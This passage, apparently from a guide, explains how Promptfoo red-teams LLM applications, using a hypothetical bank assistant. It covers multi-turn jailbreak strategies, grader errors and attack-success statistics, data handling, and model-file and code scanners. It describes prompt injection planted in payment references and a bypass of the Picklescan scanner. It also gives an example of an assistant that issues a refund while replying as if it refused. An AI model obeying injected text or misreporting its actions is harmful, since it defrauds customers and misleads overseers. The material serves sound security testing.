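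Promptfoo's multi-turn strategies draw on outside research, including Microsoft's Crescendo method and Meta's GOAT. In November 2025 it added Hydra, which shares findings across all the conversations in a scan. On its February 2026 page, Promptfoo recommends these three for chatbots, along with a strategy that simulates a mischievous user. It describes multi-turn strategies as its most effective and most expensive.

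They also require an assistant that remembers the conversation, as the bank's does. If the developers haven't linked the messages to one session, each message will look like the start of a new chat and the strategy will fail. The report could then show no vulnerabilities to a kind of attack that never took place.

Hostile conversations can also change data, so the bank should restore its test accounts between conversations or use separate accounts for each one, as in its other agent tests.

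### How many probes a scan sends

The number of base probes is the number of plugins multiplied by the tests for each. Promptfoo's default was five tests per plugin in both July 2025 and July 2026, so the bank's six plugins produce 30 base probes. A strategy that makes one new version of each probe adds another 30, and two such strategies add 60:

```
base probes:            6 plugins × 5 tests   = 30
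transformed probes:     30 × 2 strategies     = 60
total:                  30 + 60               = 90
```

If the bank turned off `basic`, only the 60 transformed probes would remain. If it layered the two changes, the scan would have 30 transformed probes instead of 60, because `layer` keeps only the final version.

This arithmetic doesn't work for refinement and conversations, where one probe can lead to many messages. Suppose the bank ran all of these strategies, with a limit of five turns for each conversation:

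| Part of the scan | Most requests to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Base probes | 30 |
| Two fixed transformations | 60 |
| `jailbreak`, four rounds per probe | 120 |
| One multi-turn strategy, five turns per probe | 150 |
| Total | 360 |

Only a quarter of these requests come from the 90 probes in the simple count. A scan's size therefore means little unless the report specifies whether size is measured in base probes, finished attacks or individual messages.

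The configuration page listed `jailbreak` and `prompt-injection` as the default strategies in July 2025. By July 2026 it listed `basic`, `jailbreak:meta` and `jailbreak:composite`, which combines several published techniques. With six plugins, `jailbreak:meta` alone could send 300 requests, compared with 120 for the older `jailbreak`. Two teams that accepted the defaults a year apart could therefore have run scans of very different strength.

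According to Promptfoo's July 2025 guide, a scan costs anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. The bank can control the cost by running expensive strategies only on the plugins that matter most. It should probably also generate more probes for those plugins. If one in five `bola` probes would expose another customer's records, five independent probes would miss the fault about 33% of the time. Adding 15 more independent base probes would reduce that to about 1%.

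### Scanners that survey the application first

In 2025 Promptfoo began to automate finding out what a system can do, which is usually a human security tester's first step. The July 2025 documentation includes a command, `promptfoo redteam discover`, that starts a Target Discovery Agent. This agent questions the target until it has a profile of the target's purpose, limits, tools and view of who the user is. Developers can use the profile to improve the description of the target's purpose in their configuration.

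The profile contains only what the target reports about itself. The bank's assistant might omit a tool or describe one that doesn't exist, so the developers should compare the profile with the real configuration. The comparison also shows how much an outsider could learn just by asking.

In *Next Generation of Red Teaming for LLM Agents*, a post from summer 2025, Promptfoo engineer Steven Klein explained why the company wanted a scanner that went further than its existing multi-turn attacks. Those attacks kept trying to persuade shopping assistants to reveal other customers' orders. In the systems Klein had seen, ordinary code took the customer's identity from the login session and restricted the lookup to that customer, so the model could not release anyone else's orders even if the attacker persuaded it to try.

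The new agent first surveys the target. In Klein's example, it learns that a support assistant can open tickets, then gets the tool's name and the data it requires. Next, it ranks possible attacks by the owner's priorities, the harm to the business and the weaknesses found so far. Separate agents then carry out the attacks, judge the results and revise the plan. The system remembers information between phases, so an identifier that the target reveals early can be useful in a later test of a different tool.

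For the bank, such a planner might concentrate on the refund tool and give low priority to persuasion aimed at the lookup function, once that function is limited to the customer's own account. Klein's reasoning is sound, but the post gives little evidence of how well the agent works. Its sample plan comes from a deliberately vulnerable system that Promptfoo built for testing, where any user could run database commands. Klein doesn't compare how many real faults the new agent and the older strategies found in the same applications.

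Restricting the lookup function also doesn't stop the attack from the first section, in which a fraudster plants text in a payment reference. The victim is logged in, so the function correctly returns her own records, including the fraudster's text. A scan that only sends chat messages can't test this, because the hostile text has to arrive as data. Promptfoo's `indirect-prompt-injection` plugin puts text into a prompt variable, so it suits testing the model alone, using a prompt with a `{{records}}` field. To test the finished assistant, the bank could write a target script that stores each probe in the reference of a test payment, then asks an ordinary question about recent transactions and returns the answer for grading.

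## What a red-team result measures

An LLM judge, which Promptfoo calls the grader, reads the assistant's reply to each probe and decides whether the attack worked. The failures, risk scores and attack success rates in the final report all depend on its verdicts.

### How the grader decides

The grader applies the plugin's criteria, such as the bank's refund rule for `policy`, taking the stated purpose into account. It returns a pass if the assistant behaved as intended and a fail if it didn't, with a reason and a score from 0 (a complete violation) to 1. Promptfoo counts replies that it can't parse as errors, separately from passes and fails.

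In May 2026, Promptfoo's *About the Grader* listed GPT-5 as the default grader. Developers can adjust its standards. By July 2025 they could give a plugin sample replies with the correct verdicts and reasons, and by May 2026 they could also write plain-language guidance, which overrides the plugin's criteria where the two conflict. The bank might write that explaining how to dispute a charge is required behaviour and should pass. The guidance has to be narrow, because "discussing refunds is fine" could make the grader accept the unauthorised promises that the `policy` plugin looks for.

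### A false alarm and a missed failure

Suppose the test account's records show that branch staff approved a refund of the $12 fee. In a `policy` probe, the customer insists that the money is on its way and demands written confirmation. The assistant checks the records and confirms the refund, as the bank's rule allows. But the bank's configuration extracts only the answer from the assistant's response, so the grader doesn't receive the records. The answer looks like a refund promised under pressure, and the grader fails it. The bank could prevent this false alarm by listing the approved refund in the purpose, or by testing with an account that has no approved refund.

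Now suppose that in an `rbac` probe, a customer claims to be a branch manager and asks for the same refund. The assistant calls the refund tool, then replies that only staff can approve refunds and that it has passed the request on. The refund has gone through, but the reply reads like a refusal, so the grader marks a pass. A better purpose description wouldn't help, because the evidence isn't in the reply. The bank would need a trace or a check of the test database to catch the failure.

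Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* uses "false positive" for both false alarms and missed failures, although security testers normally use the term only for false alarms. A team told that false positives have fallen therefore needs to know which kind. The page attributes most errors to missing context. It contrasts a one-line purpose, "This is a company chatbot for employees", with a description that lists what a basic employee may and may not see. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* also says the main cause of false alarms is a purpose that lacks detail. Neither page gives an error rate for the grader.

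Developers can read the grader's reasons and correct its verdicts by hand. Reviewing the outputs marked as failures, where people naturally start, uncovers only false alarms, so the bank also has to read some of the passes to find failures the grader missed.

### Severity and risk scores

Promptfoo's report groups failures by vulnerability type and severity (low, medium, high or critical). The severity comes from the plugin, so it reflects how serious that kind of fault could be, regardless of what the particular reply contained. An `rbac` failure that reveals a staff phone number gets the same level as one that pays out $10,000. Developers can change each plugin's level, and the bank would probably set `bola` to critical.

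By July 2026, according to Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring*, the report also gave each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. The method adapts CVSS, a standard system for rating software vulnerabilities. It adds four parts, three of which depend on the attack success rate, r:

```
impact              = 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical)
exploitability      = 1.5 + 2.5 × r       (0 if no attack succeeded)
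human factor        = h × (0.8 + 0.2 × r)
complexity penalty  = 0.1 + 0.4 × r       (easy attacks only)
```

The value of h is 1.5 for an attack that almost anyone could carry out by hand, and lower for harder ones. If one of the bank's five `bola` probes succeeds with a plain request, r is 0.2 and the score is 4 + 2 + 1.26 + 0.18 = 7.44, which counts as high. If the bank then runs 15 more probes and the assistant resists them all, r falls to 0.05 and the score to 6.96, which counts as medium.

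That small change could decide whether the assistant goes live, because Promptfoo suggests blocking a release when the score for the whole system is above 7.0. The system score is the highest individual score plus additions for further serious vulnerabilities. Twenty probes give a better estimate of the success rate than five, but the assistant has exposed a customer's account either way. The score would also be 7.44 if all five replies were good and one was wrongly marked as a failure, so the bank should read the failed conversation before relying on the number.

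### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks judged to have succeeded. An attack here usually means a goal, such as obtaining another customer's balance, and an attacker may make many attempts at one goal. If any successful attempt counts, the ASR rises with the number of attempts. When each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

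```
1 − (1 − p)^K

p = 0.05, K = 20:   1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64
```

The same assistant and the same attack can therefore give an ASR of 5% for a single try or 64% for an attacker who makes twenty tries, and both figures are useful.

The jump depends on how the risk is spread across goals. If every goal has a 5% chance per attempt, twenty attempts raise the ASR to 64%. If one goal in twenty always succeeds and the others never do, the ASR stays at 5% however often the attacker tries. The single-attempt average is the same in both cases, so the bank would have to repeat each probe several times to tell them apart.

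The grader's errors change the ASR too. Suppose 5% of attacks really succeed, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 10% of the failed attacks:

```
reported ASR = 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95
             = 0.045 + 0.095
             = 0.14
```

The report would show 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the reported successes would be false alarms. Most attacks fail, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

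Repeated attempts make this worse, because a single false alarm is enough for the attack to count as a success. If a grader wrongly flags 10% of replies and its mistakes are independent, an assistant that never fails would still have a reported ASR of 10% after one attempt, 34% after four (the default limit for `jailbreak`) and 88% after twenty. Real mistakes tend to cluster on similar replies, and a good grader may make far fewer. But part of the apparent strength of a strategy that makes many attempts can still come from grading errors.

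### Why rates from different papers don't compare

In Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* (December 2025), D'Angelo argued that differences in the number of attempts, the prompts and the judge can shift an ASR by 50 percentage points or more, even when the attack is the same. The company keeps a database of more than 400 papers on attacks, and D'Angelo wrote that its engineers often can't reproduce a reported ASR without reconstructing details that the paper leaves out.

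An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% after one attempt, 9.6% after ten, 39.5% after fifty and 98% after 392. D'Angelo chose 392 because one published comparison allowed one method 392 attempts and the other only one. A reader can estimate the chance of success per attempt as p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K), where K is the number of attempts, but only if the paper gives K and the attempts were independent. Many methods also stop at the first success, so two attacks with the same ASR can differ greatly in cost. D'Angelo therefore recommended also reporting the typical number of attempts and the cost of each success.

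His evidence on prompts came from an audit of ten supposedly harmful questions about political activities, checked against OpenAI's usage policy. For one question, an answer would clearly have broken the policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many only asked whether the model could help with something, such as writing campaign emails. The study that used these questions reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category. Answering harmless questions doesn't make a model unsafe, so these rates reflect the choice of questions more than the safety of the models.

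D'Angelo gave an example of judge error in which 50% of attacks succeed against each of two systems. On system A's replies, the judge catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, for a reported attack success rate of 46%. On system B's, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, for a reported rate of 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal that it makes two equally vulnerable systems look different.

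D'Angelo recommends publishing the number of attempts, the model settings, the prompts, the policy they test, the judge's error rates and the attack success rate with no attack strategy. Promptfoo users can measure that last figure by running a scan with an empty list of strategies. If many plain requests count as successful attacks, the prompts or the grading criteria may be at fault. D'Angelo also claims that specific criteria make different judges agree, but gives no measurements. Pombal and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since judges in their study favoured their own outputs even on objective criteria.

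### Two conditions for a valid comparison

D'Angelo took the audit, the judge example and the 392-to-1 comparison from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026), a NeurIPS paper by Microsoft researchers. The researchers treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as a survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients. They argue that red-teaming studies often make invalid comparisons, like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

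They set two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are comparable. Researchers have to define what counts as success, which population of goals they care about, and what the attacker knows and may do, including how many attempts count. The second, measurement validity, is that the test measures those quantities accurately, with prompts that represent the goals and a judge that applies the definition of success correctly.

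The 392-to-1 comparison fails the first condition. In a 2023 study of the open model Llama 2, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older one, GCG. For each goal, Generation Exploitation samples eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and keeps the most harmful, while the researchers generated only one reply with GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that GCG produces 500 candidate attacks for each goal and that testing 392 of those would have been a fairer comparison, though they don't claim that GCG is better.

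They also reran the Llama 2 experiments with 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature because more prompts had a small chance of success instead of almost none. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the single-attempt ASR rose more clearly, so repeated sampling doesn't fully explain the effect of temperature on that model.

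Repeating a plain request can rival an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per goal. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the best method had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain prompts 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0 and got 83%. They used a different judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but new methods need to beat this baseline. The result also depends on the attacker's control of the settings, since a visitor to the bank's website can repeat a question 50 times but can't raise the model's temperature.

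The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In results the paper cites, an attack had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge. Using the same judge for both models doesn't solve the problem, since it may misread one model's style of refusal more often than the other's. The researchers recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

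The same problem affects comparisons within the bank's own report. If 40% of `policy` probes and 20% of `bola` probes succeed, the `policy` probes may have been harder to resist, so the assistant isn't necessarily weaker on refunds. Comparing results before and after a fix is more reliable if the bank keeps the same probes, attempt limits and grader. Even then, the bank should check some verdicts by hand, because a fix such as telling the assistant to explain every refusal at length could change the grader's error rate as well as the assistant's.

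### Promptfoo's "ASR increase" bands

In February 2026, Promptfoo's strategy table still gave each method a band under the heading "ASR Increase". Most encodings, such as Base64, had 20–30%, `jailbreak` had 60–80%, and the multi-turn attacks Crescendo, GOAT and Hydra had 70–90%. Promptfoo describes the top band elsewhere as "70–90% more successful attacks", which suggests a relative increase. A reader could easily take the bands for percentage points instead, and the difference is enormous for an assistant that fails in 5% of plain attacks:

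| Strategy | Band | New ASR if the increase is relative | New ASR if it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 20–30% | 6–6.5% | 25–35% |
| `jailbreak` | 60–80% | 8–9% | 65–85% |
| Crescendo, GOAT, Hydra | 70–90% | 8.5–9.5% | 75–95% |

Promptfoo doesn't name the models, prompts, attempt limits or judges behind the bands, details that D'Angelo had asked other researchers to publish two months earlier. The 50–70% band for the `retry` strategy doesn't measure the strength of an attack. The strategy reuses probes that have already worked, so selection alone should make it succeed more often than new probes would.

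Results from Cisco, the networking company, suggest that no fixed band could hold for every target. Cisco compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. With several turns, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 18.10% to 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4, but fell by almost 35 percentage points on Nova Lite. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the multi-turn ASR by about 45 points. Cisco was comparing models rather than Promptfoo's strategies, so this evidence is indirect.

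The bank can still use the table to decide which attacks to try first. It would make sense to start with the adaptive attacks if the budget allows, and not to expect much from `camelCase`, listed at 0–5%. But the bank can't use the table to work out what success rate to expect, or whether its assistant did better than average.

### Trials by other people

In February 2026, the security firm NVISO published *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, which describes a hands-on trial with a small chatbot built to be vulnerable. The chatbot had tools for checking the weather, fetching company documents and sending email, all of which returned invented data. An ordinary user was allowed to use only the weather tool. No code enforced that rule, so it depended on the model following a note about the user's permissions at the start of each message.

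Tanguy Snoeck, the consultant who ran the trial, used the `bfla`, `bola` and `rbac` plugins. The grader passed 93.33% of the tests, but Snoeck found a successful attack that it had missed and corrected the figure to 86.66%. With the `jailbreak` strategy, the pass rate after his corrections was 73.3%. The post calls this a 10% increase in successful attacks, though the two corrected pass rates differ by about 13 percentage points.

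Those percentages fit 15 tests, the number that three plugins produce at Promptfoo's default of five each. If so, the grader detected one of the two successful attacks in the first run, and `jailbreak` raised the number of successful attacks from two to four. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and `jailbreak` also had several attempts at each goal. Still, the plain scan found the flaw that NVISO had planted. The trial also shows that the ASR can be a poor measure of a design fault, because the model rejected about 87% of the plain attacks even though the chatbot's code had no access control.

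In one failed test, the chatbot claimed to show the contents of a file of airline contract rates, and the grader failed it for that claim. A model that invented the contents without opening any file would probably have failed for the same reason. NVISO's chatbot did have a document tool, but on a real system a tester should confirm such a finding in the tool logs before reporting a leak.

A larger comparison came later from a competitor. Brenninkmeijer, in *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks*, tested Promptfoo, DeepTeam and Evaluatorq, which his employer, Orq, makes. He ran them on three models, each set up as a weakly protected agent, as a hardened agent and with no agent at all. Because each tool has its own judge, he had a panel of three other models regrade every reply and took the majority verdict:

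| Tool | Success on the weak agent | Success on the hardened agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluatorq | 47.3% | 14.9% |
| Promptfoo | 28.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepTeam | 22.0% | 4.6% |

The tools' own judges counted 0.86 to 2.47 times as many successes as the panel on the same attacks. DeepTeam would have ranked first instead of last by its own judge's count. These differences support the Microsoft researchers' warning about judges, although the panel also consisted of language models, which were unanimous on only 83.1% of cases.

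The ranking of the scanners is weaker evidence. They generated different attacks in different numbers, and Brenninkmeijer acknowledges both his possible bias and the lack of a clear winner. The agents had no working tools, so Promptfoo's access-control plugins, which matter most to the bank, had nothing real to exploit. The study also measures how often attacks succeed, not how many separate faults a scanner finds, so a scanner could score well by exploiting one fault a hundred times while missing nine others.

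The hardening results are more useful. Better instructions in the system prompt cut the attack success rate by 68% to 79%, depending on the tool, and the type of target explained more than twice as much of the variation as the choice of tool. Promptfoo's GOAT strategy succeeded in 80% of attacks on the weak agent and 5% on the hardened one. Multi-turn methods averaged 28%, while encodings and similar tricks stayed below 13%. This matches the rough order of Promptfoo's bands.

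Promptfoo is often mentioned alongside two other open-source tools, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. Webster writes in *Promptfoo vs Garak* that Promptfoo generates attacks for a particular application, while garak mainly draws on a fixed library of attacks from research. Promptfoo describes PyRIT as a set of building blocks for security researchers designing their own tests. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe all three as tools that operators must configure themselves. They work for Dreadnode, which offers an agent to do the configuration, so they too have a product to promote.

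These descriptions can help a team choose a tool that suits its way of working, but they don't show which tool finds more faults. Nobody seems to have published a study that ran Promptfoo beside garak or PyRIT on the same targets, or one that measured what share of a set of planted faults Promptfoo finds. Researchers could do both by building an application with, say, twenty separate faults, giving each tool the same budget, and counting the faults it finds and the false alarms it raises.

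### What a clean scan shows

A confirmed failure is strong evidence. If the assistant reads out another customer's balance once, the fault exists, whatever the ASR. A clean scan is much weaker evidence, and how weak depends partly on the number of probes. If n independent probes all fail to break the assistant, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

```
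1 − 0.05^(1/n)

n = 5:     45%
n = 30:    9.5%
n = 100:   3%
```

Five clean `bola` probes, the default number, do not rule out that almost half of such probes would succeed. Even 100 clean probes would allow a success rate of 3%, and at that rate an attacker who tried fifty times would have about a 78% chance of getting through at least once. These figures assume that the grader catches every successful attack.

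More importantly, the limit applies only to probes like those in the scan. It doesn't cover kinds of attack that the plugins don't generate, or attacks that arrive by another route, such as the fraudster's payment reference. A human attacker may also have information that the attacker model lacks, such as the names of the bank's internal systems.

A scan can also find no problems because it didn't work. If the test customer's login expires halfway through, the assistant may answer every later probe with a request to log in. The grader would probably pass all of those replies because they reveal nothing. The bank can check for this by scanning a copy of the assistant whose lookup function has been deliberately changed to return any account. If `bola` finds no problems in that copy either, the scan isn't working.

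### Failed probes as regression tests

A probe that exposes a real fault is worth rerunning with the `retry` strategy after a fix and after later changes, because a new prompt or model can bring the fault back. The bank should report these results separately from those of new probes, because probes chosen because they succeeded before can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

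One pass after a fix proves little if the attack worked only occasionally. A probe that succeeds once in twenty attempts will fail 95% of the time without any fix. The bank would need 59 failed attempts in a row, with the cache off, to say with 95% confidence that the success rate had dropped below 5%. It should also try the same attack in different words, since a developer can easily write an instruction that blocks only one phrasing.

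For some faults, an ordinary software test is better because it needs no grader and gives the same result every time. If the bank repairs the `bola` failure by restricting the lookup function to the logged-in customer's account, a test can log in as the holder of account 4471, request account 4417 and check that no data comes back. The old probe is still worth running against the whole assistant, in case a developer later adds a second tool that can read accounts without the restriction.

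## What runs locally, what uses Promptfoo's servers and what was sold

The name Promptfoo covers a free program, an online service that the program uses for some tasks, and a paid product for companies. The bank's developers could use the free program without paying, but a red-team scan with the default settings sends data to Promptfoo's servers.

### What the licence covers

The MIT licence covers the program's code, which anyone may copy, change, redistribute or sell, even inside a closed commercial product, if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The bank could rewrite the grader for its own use without publishing the changes. If Promptfoo released later versions under a stricter licence, the bank could keep using and modifying its existing copy. The code comes with no warranty.

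The licence gives no right to use the online service. Someone who copied the code and lost access to the service could still run evaluations, but some red-team plugins would stop working.

### Data in an ordinary evaluation

During an evaluation, Promptfoo runs on the developer's machine and sends each prompt directly to the chosen model provider. Promptfoo said in July 2025 that its staff had no access to these requests or the replies. However, when the bank compares GPT-4.1 with a Claude model, OpenAI and Anthropic both receive the system prompt, the customer's question and any account records in the prompt. If an LLM grades the answer, that model's provider receives the answer too, and the default `similar` check sends it to OpenAI to compute an embedding. The text stays on the bank's machine only if the model being tested and any model used to check its answers run there, for example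 through Ollama.

Two evaluation features also send text to Promptfoo. The `promptfoo share` command uploads the results and creates a link to them. In July 2025, Promptfoo kept shared inputs and outputs for two weeks, and a link was public unless the developer had logged in to an organisation's account. Promptfoo also generates the simulated user's messages on its own servers unless the developer changes the settings, according to its March 2026 privacy policy. The next message depends on the assistant's last reply, so the servers presumably receive the replies as well.

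A configuration file can also be unsafe to open even when Promptfoo runs locally. According to Promptfoo's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the program runs with the user's permissions and executes any code in the configuration without a sandbox to limit what the code can reach. The bank should treat a configuration file from a stranger like any other unknown program.

### Data in a red-team scan

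By default, Promptfoo supplies the models that write the attacks and grade the replies. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the program on the developer's machine requests each attack from the online service. If an attack fails, the program requests a follow-up and sends context from the earlier attempts.

Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, in its October 2026 version, lists what the service receives when the developer has no OpenAI key or ChatGPT login for the program to use:

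- To generate attacks, it receives the application's purpose, the plugin settings and the user's email address.
- To grade replies, it receives the prompt, the target's reply and the grading criteria.

Promptfoo would therefore learn from the bank's purpose description what the assistant can access and who may issue refunds. The assistant's replies can be more sensitive. If a `bola` probe works, the assistant reveals another customer's balance, which the program then sends to Promptfoo for grading. For this reason alone, the bank should fill its test accounts with invented data.

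API keys saved as environment variables stay on the machine, as do files that the configuration doesn't include. But Promptfoo warns that it receives any login token or request example that a developer pastes into its setup forms. The bank's configuration reads its token from an environment variable, which is safer.

If the developer has set an OpenAI key, the program uses their OpenAI account instead of Promptfoo's servers for grading and most attack generation. Two colleagues at the bank could therefore run the same scan and send the replies to different companies if only one of them had saved an OpenAI key for an earlier evaluation. By April 2026, Promptfoo was part of OpenAI, so a bank that wanted to keep its data from both Promptfoo and OpenAI would need a local model or one from another supplier.

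### Turning off remote generation and telemetry

Developers can turn off the online features with environment variables:

```
PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION=true
PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1
PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_UPDATE=1
PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_SHARING=1
```

The first stops the program from using Promptfoo's models, so the developer has to supply others for generation and grading. Changing only the grader isn't enough, because the `redteam.provider` setting can move grading to the bank's own model while Promptfoo still writes the attacks, according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*. A narrower variable, `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REDTEAM_REMOTE_GENERATION`, leaves remote generation on for simulated users.

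Turning off remote generation weakens the scan. In October 2026, the plugins that needed the service included `bola`, `bfla`, `indirect-prompt-injection` and all the tests for bias and harmful content. Only `bola` was among the six plugins in the bank's configuration, but it tests for the fault the bank has most reason to fear. The developers could replace it with a custom plugin or with their own requests for other customers' records.

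The strategies that needed the service included GOAT, Hydra, `jailbreak:meta` and `jailbreak:composite`. The last two were among the three default strategies in July 2026, so a team that turned off remote generation and kept the defaults would have had only `basic`. Plain `jailbreak` and Crescendo didn't need the service, so the bank could use them with its own models.

Some users have accepted these losses. In October 2025, GenAIScript, Microsoft's tool for scripting language models, turned off remote generation by default for its Promptfoo scans.

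Telemetry is a record of how people use the program. In July 2025 Promptfoo called it anonymous and said it recorded only the commands a user ran and the types of assertion. By August 2026, according to Promptfoo's *Telemetry*, it also included the user's ID and email address if the local settings contained them, but still no prompts or outputs. Turning telemetry off doesn't affect users' tests. A test in an August 2025 copy of Promptfoo's code checks that the program records one last event noting that telemetry is off.

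Promptfoo cautions that turning off remote generation doesn't guarantee network isolation. Account checks and some set-up requests still run, for example. A bank that needs guaranteed isolation should also block the connections with a firewall.

### The privacy claim

In May 2025, Promptfoo claimed on its package page: "Runs 100% locally - your prompts never leave your machine". The program did run locally, but prompts left the machine whenever a developer tested a hosted model, which is probably the most common use. Scans could also use Promptfoo's servers by then, because Promptfoo (2024) had added remote execution of strategies in September 2024.

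The July 2025 documentation contained the same mistake. According to its FAQ, all data stayed on the user's machine except when the user ran the `share` command. The same page included an instruction for developers who wanted to work offline to turn off remote generation for red teaming.

By April 2026, Promptfoo had limited the claim to "LLM evals". The narrower claim is more accurate because it leaves out red-team scans, but hosted models and simulated users are still exceptions. Promptfoo doesn't receive the prompts in an ordinary evaluation unless the developer shares the results or uses a simulated user.

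### ModelAudit

Promptfoo also has two scanners that look for problems without sending prompts to an application. ModelAudit checks model files before anyone loads them. The bank rents most of its models and never handles their files, but it would need this check before using a model that one of its developers downloaded from Hugging Face.

Some model formats can be dangerous to load. A file in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, contains instructions for rebuilding the object. One of these, REDUCE, calls a function, and an attacker can choose a function that runs commands on the computer. Loading the file triggers the attack, even if nobody runs the model.

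ModelAudit takes a file, a folder or an online location as input. It reads the instructions in a model file without running them and compares the functions they call with a list of functions it treats as safe. In an example from Yash Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, it finds a call to `posix.system`, which runs an operating-system command, and reports a critical problem, with its position in the file and an explanation. It can also produce results in JSON or SARIF, a standard format for security findings. Promptfoo's *Model Scanning* lists other things it looks for, including hidden passwords and programs embedded in model files.

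Many older scanners use a list of dangerous functions instead, and Chhabria shows how an attacker can get around it. Python's `pkgutil.resolve_name` takes a function's name as text and returns the function. A malicious file can pass it the text `os:system` and then call the result. Picklescan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, detected only the call to `resolve_name`, which wasn't on its list, so it reported the file as clean. Promptfoo published this flaw on 3 March 2026, and Picklescan's maintainers fixed it. A list of safe functions avoids the problem but can flag harmless files that use unusual functions.

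In a March 2026 post, Chhabria wrote that Promptfoo had released ModelAudit under the MIT licence "last week", so the release was in late February or March. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit*, the page for an earlier package, version 0.2.5, already lists the licence as MIT. The 2026 release may therefore have opened the project to outside developers without being the first version under that licence.

The main published comparison, Webster's *ModelAudit vs ModelScan*, is older. It describes a June 2025 test that ran ModelAudit 0.1.0 and ModelScan, a rival scanner from Protect AI, on 11 files. ModelAudit reported 16 issues and ModelScan reported 3, partly because the tools count issues differently. For one malicious pickle file, ModelAudit counted the REDUCE instruction and the function it called as separate issues, while ModelScan reported only the function. Counting files is fairer, and ModelAudit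 found problems in 8 files while ModelScan found them in 3. ModelScan couldn't read five of the 11 files, so the test mostly shows that ModelAudit handles more formats. Promptfoo also chose the files. Chhabria repeats the 16-to-3 result nine months later without giving the test's date.

Chhabria's evidence on false alarms is also weaker than the post's opening suggests. The opening refers to thousands of real models and no false positives, but the post goes on to describe more than 1,000 models scanned during development, a final run on 100 models with no false alarms, and another 200 or so that came up clean. The developers had been fixing false alarms on real models between rounds, so the final run may have included models they had already used to tune the scanner. Even if all 100 were new, finding no false alarms would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%.

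People can also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Chhabria lists four Hugging Face models that ModelAudit flagged as critical and most other scanners passed. One is a demonstration file with four malicious operations. The other three use loading patterns that attackers also use, but the post doesn't show that any of them contains an attack. A cautious bank might block all four, while a researcher who had saved an ordinary model in pickle format would probably call the warning a false alarm.

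Chhabria recommends using safetensors where possible because the format cannot contain executable code. The post cites a 2025 finding that about 45% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle.

### Code scanning

The second scanner reviews changes to an application's source code. Promptfoo engineer Dane Schneider introduced it as a tool for GitHub in the blog post *Building a Security Scanner for LLM Apps*. The post appeared no later than 20 December 2025, when Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, saved a summary of it.

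The scanner checks a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review before it becomes part of the program. AI agents read the change and trace data through the rest of the code to find where the text sent to a model comes from, what the application does with the output, and which tools the model can use. If they find a problem, the scanner comments on the line, explains the risk and suggests a fix. Otherwise, it posts a comment saying it found no problems and summarizing what it checked.

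Schneider's method builds on what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who can reach an agent with all three can steal the data. Schneider adds that two conditions can be enough, such as untrusted content and the ability to take a privileged action.

Suppose a developer at the bank proposes giving the assistant its refund tool. The lookup function already feeds payment references to the model, so text a fraudster put in a reference could trigger a refund. A scanner that traced the data would find this problem, even though the new code looks harmless by itself.

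The scanner can't replace red teaming. Schneider writes that it can spot obvious weaknesses, such as a system prompt used as the only access control, but that some jailbreaks appear only after many attempts or a long conversation.

Schneider tested the scanner on changes that had introduced known vulnerabilities into open-source projects, and describes three:

| Project | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
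| Vanna.AI | Runs Python code written by a model | Flagged |
| LangChain.js | Runs database queries written by a model | Flagged |
| LlamaIndex | Runs SQL queries written by a model | Noticed but filtered out, then flagged after extra guidance |

In the LlamaIndex case, the scanner had relied on the database to enforce its own permissions. Schneider defends this default, arguing that too many warnings lead developers to ignore them all. The result changed when the scanner was given guidance not to rely on such permissions and to flag model-written content passed to privileged operations. That guidance nearly describes the fault, so the second result is little evidence of whether the scanner would find a fault nobody had described.

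The post doesn't give the total number of vulnerabilities tested or a false-alarm rate. The three faults have public identifiers from 2024, so the model behind the scanner may have learned about them in training. Schneider reports that in Promptfoo's own code the scanner was sometimes the only reviewer, human or automated, to flag a problem, but gives no count.

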